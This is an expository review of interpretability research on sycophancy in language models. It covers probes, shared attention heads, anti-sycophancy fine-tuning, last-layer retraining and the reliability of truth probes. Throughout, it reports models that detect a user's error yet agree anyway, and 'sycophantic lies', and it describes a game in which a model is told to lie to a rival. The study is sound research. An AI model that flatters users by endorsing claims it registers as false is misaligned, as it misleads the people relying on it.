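Behavioural tests can't fully separate a model that checks claims from one that has learned enough narrow rules to pass, so some researchers study the network's *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes for every word of a prompt. A model's hundreds or thousands of *attention heads* carry information from earlier words to later ones and add their results to the activations. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property, such as whether a claim is true. Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, where 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and a score near 0 means that the probe ranks false claims above true ones.

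Suppose a model used to agree with a mathematics teacher that 17 times 6 is 112, but corrects her after counterexample training. The training may have created or strengthened an internal signal that separates true products from false ones. Or the signal may have been there all along, and the training changed only whether it affects the answer. In that case, a probe should detect the teacher's error equally well before and after training.

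### The same heads with and without a user

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) compared two tasks in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the first, a user gives an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" In the second, the model judges a bare statement as true or false. The tasks had no questions in common. Pandey measured how much each attention head's output differed between right and wrong answers, then checked whether the heads with the largest differences were the same in both tasks.

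In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same for both tasks, when about one would be expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. When Pandey replaced the second task with one that didn't involve judging correctness, the overlap in Gemma-2-2B fell to 5 of 15. An untuned base model also had far more overlap than chance, so the shared heads don't come from chat training.

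Pandey concludes that a sycophantic model registers the user's error and agrees anyway. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on bare statements barely changed (69% to 70%). The heads therefore reduced sycophancy in this model. But the model judged bare statements just as well without them, so they can't be the only place where it represents truth. In Qwen3-8B, however, switching off the shared heads *lowered* sycophancy by 61 percentage points.

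Many of these heads also respond when a user gives an opinion on a question with no right answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. But the pattern they add to the activations is then almost unrelated to the one they add for factual errors.

### Before and after anti-sycophancy training

Pandey then trained two models with direct preference optimization on 1,000 pairs of responses to trivia prompts. The preferred response corrected the user in half the pairs, where the user was wrong, and agreed in the other half, where the user was right. A sham control used the same prompts but randomly shuffled the preferred and rejected responses, so the preferences followed no consistent pattern.

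To look for internal changes, Pandey trained a probe to distinguish prompts where the user is mistaken from prompts where the user is correct, then tested it on bare true and false statements. Pandey decided before the experiment that a change of less than 0.05 in the probe's AUROC would not count as meaningful.

| | Sycophancy, before → after (%) | Probe AUROC before | After training | After sham training |
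|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28 → 2 | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52 → 28 | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

(Gemma-2-2B starts from a higher rate here than in the head experiment, which used different questions.)

Sycophancy fell sharply while the probe's score stayed within the margin. This supports the third possibility, that the signal was already there and training changed its effect on the answer. That would also explain why Wei and colleagues had to filter out claims the model couldn't judge, since the model would have no signal to use on those claims.

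A comparison of two released models gives similar evidence. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B share a base model, but Meta updated the later training. Sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. When Pandey removed from each model's activations the direction that separates mistaken users from correct ones, sycophancy rose by 10.5 points in the older model and 27 in the newer one. The newer model therefore seems to depend more on this signal to resist users. Because Meta did not limit its update to sycophancy, the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one kind of training.

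The controlled experiment covers only two small models, single-turn conversations and one source of questions. The result for Gemma-2-2B is weak because Pandey's probe was not very accurate to begin with. It scored only 0.674 at the layer used to compare the model before and after training, though it reached 0.83 at a later layer. Pandey also does not report how often the trained models still agreed with users who were right.

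The larger problem is that training and testing used the same template. A model that judges claims everywhere and one that judges them only after "Am I correct?" could both produce the numbers in the table, since both would have the signal under that template. To tell them apart, a researcher could run the probe on a held-out phrasing where the trained model still agrees with mistaken users. If the probe still detected the error, training would have tied the model's use of the signal to the template. If it didn't, the signal itself would depend on the wording.

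### How a user's opinion reaches the answer

A different account of sycophancy suggests another way training could work. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used science questions that each model answered correctly without a user's opinion but got wrong when the user named a wrong option. They copied activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, to see where this restored the right answer.

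In Llama 3.1 8B, the user's opinion began to affect the model at around layer 12, but the model didn't start retrieving its answer until layer 17. A small set of early attention heads carried the opinion. Probes on these heads recovered the user's preferred answer much better than the correct one. Switching off a few of these heads removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy, though in the other two models the opinion was spread over more heads.

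In Chen and colleagues' account, the user's opinion biases the search for an answer from the start, whereas Pandey describes a model that detects an error but then overrides that detection. Both may be right, because Pandey's user asks for a verdict on a claim, while Chen and colleagues ask the model to choose among options. If the opinion does bias the search, counterexample training could reduce sycophancy merely by weakening the opinion heads, without giving any truth signal more influence. The model would then also ignore users who are right.

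Training of that kind might still generalize to new wordings, because the same heads carried the user's opinion in open-ended questions, in a second turn of the conversation, and when the user described the answer without naming it. But those heads did not account for the model's response when the user only asked "Are you sure?" In that case, Chen and colleagues found that a separate set of heads suppressed the model's original answer. This could explain why Beigi and colleagues found that a model trained on prompts containing a mistake still gave way when a user questioned its answer, though neither group has tested that link.

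### Retraining only the last layer

The idea that training can change how a model uses a feature without changing the feature itself predates this work on chat models. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested it in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They trained a network on biased data, then replaced its last layer with a new one trained on a small dataset in which the spurious cue did not predict the label. The earlier layers stayed fixed, so the new layer could only reweight the features they already computed.

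One dataset, Waterbirds, shows water birds mostly against water and land birds mostly against land. In another, MultiNLI, negation words predict contradiction. A third contains online comments labeled as toxic or not, and the cue is a mention of a demographic group, such as women or Muslims. The researchers divided each dataset into groups by label and cue, and reported accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy. One group in MultiNLI, for example, consists of entailed pairs that contain a negation, where the cue predicts the wrong label.

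| Accuracy (%), ordinary training → new last layer | Worst group | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (images) | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
| MultiNLI (BERT) | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| Toxic comments (BERT) | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

On MultiNLI, a leading method that retrained the whole network reached 77.7% on the worst group. A new last layer alone achieved about three quarters of that method's gain on MultiNLI and all of it on toxic comments. Much of BERT's reliance on these cues therefore came from how its last layer weighted features, not from a failure to represent the right ones.

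Retraining the last layer can work poorly when the original training data has no counterexamples, which fits the earlier results on ease of extraction. In one artificial test, each image had a handwritten digit above a picture of a car or a truck. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in the original training, a new last layer could not make the harder distinction between cars and trucks with high accuracy. It could do so when the original training included a small share of counterexamples.

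Later work has qualified the paper's claim that retraining the last layer is sufficient. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied the method to medical data and found that it could help the worst group but left the model susceptible to the spurious cues. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) points out that a network can discard useful features before the last layer, and reports better results from training the new classifier on features from every layer.

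*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025), the most informative follow-up for language, again used BERT on MultiNLI and toxic comments. LaBonte and others had reported in 2023 that retraining the last layer helps even when the retraining data is as unbalanced as the original data. Hill and colleagues found that the benefit comes mainly from better balance between the groups, which some methods introduce implicitly. Retraining the last layer with the original balance brought no improvement. The counterexamples therefore produced the improvement, and much of it was possible with the rest of the network fixed.

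Pandey's training could alter attention throughout the network, but the probe's score barely changed. The two experiments support each other, but the BERT results come from test sentences much like the training sentences, so they don't show that the reweighted features work on unfamiliar wording.

### Whether probes read truth or wording

All of this depends on probes detecting the properties they are meant to detect, and a probe can learn a shortcut just as a model can. In an example from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), "The city of Beijing is in China" is true but also joins two closely associated names, so a probe trained on such sentences might detect only the association. "The city of Beijing is not in China" keeps the association but is false, so negated statements act as counterexample data for the probe.

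Marks and Tegmark trained probes on LLaMA-2 models, first using plain statements about cities and then using both plain and negated ones. The combined data improved average accuracy on other datasets, but most of the gain came from one of them, a set of negated statements about Spanish words. This suggests that the probes had learned to handle negation more than to detect truth in general.

Other results are harder to attribute to wording. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another correctly classified more than 95% of the plain statements about Spanish words. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true "larger than" statements was opposite to the direction for "smaller than" statements. The two directions agreed in the 70-billion-parameter model, so the larger model appeared to have a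 more general representation.

A probe can be accurate even if the model does not use the information the probe detects. To test whether the model uses it, Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations of false statements along a probe's direction and measured how far this moved the model towards calling them true, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full effect). For their simplest probe, adding negated city statements to the training data raised the effect from 0.77 to 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model and from 0.58 to 0.81 in the larger one. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones reduced the effect from 0.71 to 0.26 in the smaller model, even though the resulting probes were more accurate.

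*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on a wider range of claims: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. But these probes scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model had dropped its own answer for the user's. A probe trained on all of these types, including sycophantic lies, did well on each. Ying and colleagues infer that models contain both general and specialised truth signals, and that a probe trained on one kind of claim may miss the general one. In an 8-billion-parameter model, however, pushing activations along the general direction made correct answers slightly less likely relative to wrong ones, while most of the specialised directions helped. A probe may therefore detect a general signal that has little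 influence on how the model answers.

They also found that chat training made models represent sycophancy less like other kinds of falsehood. Probes trained on factual and similar claims detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in base models, but only 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter chat version and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that the direction for the truth of statements was highly similar before and after such training. These findings are compatible, since training could change how models represent sycophantic answers without changing how they represent plain facts.

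The low scores are harder to reconcile with Pandey's, which reached about 0.85. The gap may come from different labels. Pandey's probe learns whether the *user's claim* is false, which is nearly the same property as whether a bare statement is false, while Ying and colleagues' probe learns whether the *model's answer* abandons what the model said before. Pandey suggests instead that ordinary probes pick up details specific to one task, while a simpler method isolates what the tasks share. That seems less likely, because Pandey's appendix describes the probe behind the high scores as logistic regression, the same type that Ying and colleagues used.

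### A failure on paraphrases

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers, and trained a probe to tell the two versions' activations apart. The probe scored at least 0.9997 on the original questions, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased questions.

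This does not contradict Pandey, because the two probes detect different things. Pandey's probe separates true claims from false ones within a single model, while the other separates two models and could succeed by recognising traces of their fine-tuning. A control in the same study shows how easily that can happen, because a probe also scored 0.99 to 1.00 at telling apart two versions trained on random data unrelated to honesty. Pandey's probe carried over from one template to another with new questions, but Pandey did not test it on a range of paraphrases.

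The drop may be due mainly to different training settings rather than wording. The original probe worked almost perfectly on questions from entirely different subjects in four of the five models, so it would be surprising if replacing a few words made it fail. The paper reports that the fine-tuned models in the paraphrase test may have had different training settings from the main ones, because the original computing environment was lost. A probe that detected traces of one fine-tuning run could fail on another, whatever the wording.

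Probes that separate true statements from false ones within one model give better evidence about wording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reworded statements from four datasets without changing their meaning, making them less and less like the models' pretraining text. It concludes that models internally separate true statements from false ones by relying on superficial resemblance to familiar text. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that several common probes confidently labelled statements as true or false when they were neither, apparently because the probes had picked up features that only correlate with truth. If counterexample training works by making answers depend more on such a signal, it should help least where the wording is unusual.

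### When truth and the expected answer coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training examples can make a probe's results badly misleading. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations can't distinguish them. Such a probe scored 0.006 on conversations with a rival, as if the model had reversed the true value. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The model had kept the true value throughout, though perhaps only as a copy of what the prompt stated.

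Comparisons before and after training carry a related risk, because newly trained probes can show an apparent internal change where a fixed probe shows almost none. Jayabahu gave one model, with unchanged weights, 14 different instructions. Under one of them, a newly trained probe scored 0.080 with rivals, while a probe trained once under a reference instruction scored 0.986. Both scored perfectly with allies. Pandey doesn't specify whether the probes before and after training were the same. Using both new and fixed probes would strengthen the comparison.

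Pandey's two tasks also share an ambiguity of the kind Jayabahu describes. In both tasks, a wrong claim calls for a negative reply, either "no" to the user's "Am I correct?" or "false" as the verdict on a bare statement. The probe might detect that the claim is false, or that a negative reply is called for. Pandey's analysis of Gemma-2-2B is consistent with the second possibility, since one end of the shared direction favours words such as "none" and "nothing" and the other favours "yes" and "agreed". Either way, the model must have distinguished right claims from wrong ones. To find out which property the probe detects, a researcher could have the mathematics teacher say that 17 times 6 is 112 and ask, "Am I mistaken?" Her claim is still false, but the right reply is now "yes".
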